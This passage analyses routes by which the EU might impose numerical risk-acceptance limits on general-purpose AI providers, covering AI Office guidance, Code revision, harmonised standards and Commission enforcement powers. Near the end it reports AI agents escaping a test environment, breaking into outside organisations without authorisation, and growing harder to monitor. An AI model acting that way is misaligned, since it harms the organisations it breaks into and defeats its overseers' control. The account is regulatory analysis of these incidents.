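Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* recognise that they must read the safety chapter "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". This is more general than the December 2024 wording, which mentioned guidance on unacceptable risk, but it still allows for such guidance.

Measure 4.1 vaguely requires "appropriate" tiers and a justification that the risks are "acceptable", and the AI Office could issue guidance explaining what it considers appropriate or acceptable. The Commission has already used guidance to supply one number that the Act lacks, the 10^23 training operations above which a model usually counts as general-purpose.

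But guidance can't rewrite the chapter, and Measure 3.4 expressly allows companies to estimate risk in words, so the AI Office could hardly use guidance to forbid that. It could more easily introduce a common scale of capability tiers, because companies already have to define their tiers by capabilities. A common scale would restore much of what the drafters removed in March 2025.

The AI Office could also publish a number as a reference point. For example, it could expect a fuller justification from any company that estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at more than 0.1%. A company could still defend a higher limit, and only the Court of Justice could rule definitively on whether Article 55 allowed it.

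The closest thing to such guidance so far covers a different part of the chapter. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which deals with who within a company is responsible for managing risk. It examines the text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a checklist. The study comes from DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, but it is unclear whether it counts as AI Office guidance.

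There does not seem to be a similar study of Commitment 4, which contains the rules on risk acceptance. Such a study would have to deal with numerical limits, since aviation and nuclear power use them. The AI Office has also reported on a workshop about the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, but that workshop was about who should check a model, not how much risk is acceptable.

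### Keeping up with the state of the art

Signatories also promise to keep their Frameworks state of the art. They must reassess a Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Their methods of modelling and estimating risk must be state of the art too. If one company developed a clearly better numerical method, the others might therefore have to adopt it or an equally good one.

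In the earlier hypothetical example, however, Alder could use the same estimation method as Birch and still accept a higher risk. Under this route, every company might therefore have to produce a number, but each could still choose its own limit.

Confidentiality also slows the spread of methods, because Birch would send its unredacted Framework to the AI Office but not to Alder. A published method, such as SaferAI's, can spread more easily. The chapter encourages companies to share evaluation methods.

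The chapter's rules on incidents may have more immediate effects. A company may have to reassess its Framework early if a serious incident or near miss, involving its own model or a similar one, suggests that the risks from one of its models are unacceptable. When one developer's agent breaks into another organisation's systems, that developer's competitors may therefore have to re-examine their own limits. They must check that their Frameworks are adequate, but they can do so without using a number.

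### Revising the Code

The simplest way to introduce a numerical limit would be to write it into Measure 4.1. Article 56 tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating reviews of codes of practice, particularly as standards emerge. According to Dastra, a compliance software company, this Code is due for review at least every two years, which would mean by summer 2027. The Commission does not appear to have announced a review.

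A revision could also require numerical estimates for cyber risk only, or restore the preference for numbers that the drafters dropped after March 2025. Either of these smaller changes would be easier to defend legally than a maximum probability of harm.

This route's main weakness is that a company that objected to a numerical limit could refuse to sign the revised Code and comply with the Act in some other way. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives. A numerical limit in the Code would therefore put some pressure on a company like Meta without binding it.

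The Digital Omnibus made this weakness worse by removing the Commission's power to give a code general validity. That power might have let the Commission extend a numerical limit to companies that never signed the code.

The Omnibus did not delay the duties in Article 55, which cover models with systemic risk. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), it postponed the rules for certain "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. "High-risk" is a separate category that covers systems companies use for sensitive purposes such as recruitment.

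Parliament and the member states could go further and write a limit into Article 55. That would be the surest way to bind every provider, and it would partly answer Palumbo's objection that legislators should make such choices. But it would be slow, and the number would be hard to correct if the estimates behind it proved wrong.

### Harmonised standards

The Code is an interim measure until harmonised standards are in place. In the chapter, signatories already recognise that they may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics.

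A standard could set a numerical limit, and companies would have a strong reason to follow it, because a standard brings the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks. A company that exceeded the limit would have to persuade the authorities by other means that it complied with the law. Standards are voluntary, so the limit would not be a legal prohibition, but it could have a similar effect in practice.

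Under Article 41 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can also write "common specifications" itself if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A company that departs from the specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the specifications contained a numerical limit, a company that wanted to accept more risk than the limit allowed would find it very hard to show equivalence.

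The EU does not seem close to setting a numerical limit. No harmonised standard for Article 55 appears to exist, and the fallback is available only after a request for a standard has failed. A standard for testing capabilities is likely to come before one that limits risk, since experts can agree on tests more easily. Palumbo's objection to delegating political choices would also apply to the standards bodies.

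### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the four main articles:

- **Article 91** allows the Commission to demand documents and information.
- **Article 92** allows it to evaluate a model and demand access to it.
- **Article 93** allows it to order a provider to meet its duties, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
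- **Article 101** allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

For any company with a turnover above EUR 500 million, the percentage is the higher figure. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives false, incomplete or misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural rules. It is in force from 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for a model's source code, its weights (the learned values that determine how it behaves) and any other access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did.

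In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the law. A provider that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to respond.

With these powers, the Commission can check the measurable tiers that companies set under the Code. If a company reports that its model cannot complete a simulated break-in, the Commission's evaluators can run the test themselves. They cannot test a yearly probability of harm this way, but they could examine the assumptions behind it.

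The Commission could also set a numerical limit for an individual company through enforcement. Under Article 93, it can order safeguards if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The order could specify how well the safeguards must perform, for instance by requiring them to stop at least 39 of every 40 attempts at a particular kind of misuse.

Alternatively, the provider could propose the figure. An order usually follows a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can then make these binding. The procedural rules allow the Commission to reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments. Either way, the limit would bind only one provider, and it would probably apply to safeguards or capabilities rather than the total risk of harm.

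The Commission would find it much harder to fine a company just for accepting a 0.4% risk when a competitor accepts 0.1%. It would have to show that Article 55 requires the lower figure, and the article contains no figure. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company had ignored its own criteria or could not justify them. If the company challenged the decision in court, the judgment might begin to clarify how much mitigation is enough.

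### What the Commission has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission has not published the questions, but some may have concerned acceptance criteria.

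OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises further details from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their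 models. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Commission would have to settle that question before it could argue that the companies had accepted too much risk.

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

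The question about risk assessment is the most relevant of these to the argument over thresholds, because a company that now thinks a cyberattack is more likely should also reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. But the Commission has not said publicly that it has questioned any provider's acceptance criteria. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

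### What advocates have asked for since July 2025

The most prominent recent demands are for enforcement. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety organisation CeSIA called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. Two members of the European Parliament and Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

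The letter also points out that the most demanding duties rely on what providers say about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify these claims, including the computation and test results companies report. Uuk's summary of the letter mentions no numerical limit, but verification would still matter if the EU set one, because a company could otherwise meet the limit by reporting a convenient estimate.

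GovAI's report focuses on whether the AI Office can compare companies. It finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and it makes nine recommendations for more complete and comparable assessments. Without such assessments, a common limit on biological risk would mean little.

The clearest published support for a numerical limit since July 2025 is Papadatos's hope that future regulation will work towards explicit limits like aviation's. He expressed this in a magazine article, not in a submission to the AI Office or a standards body. Other groups may have asked for one privately.

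Civil society also has a new formal channel. On 16 November 2026, the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs, to represent non-commercial views. The Forum's members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for their advice. A group that wants a numerical limit could try to get acceptable risk added to those topics.
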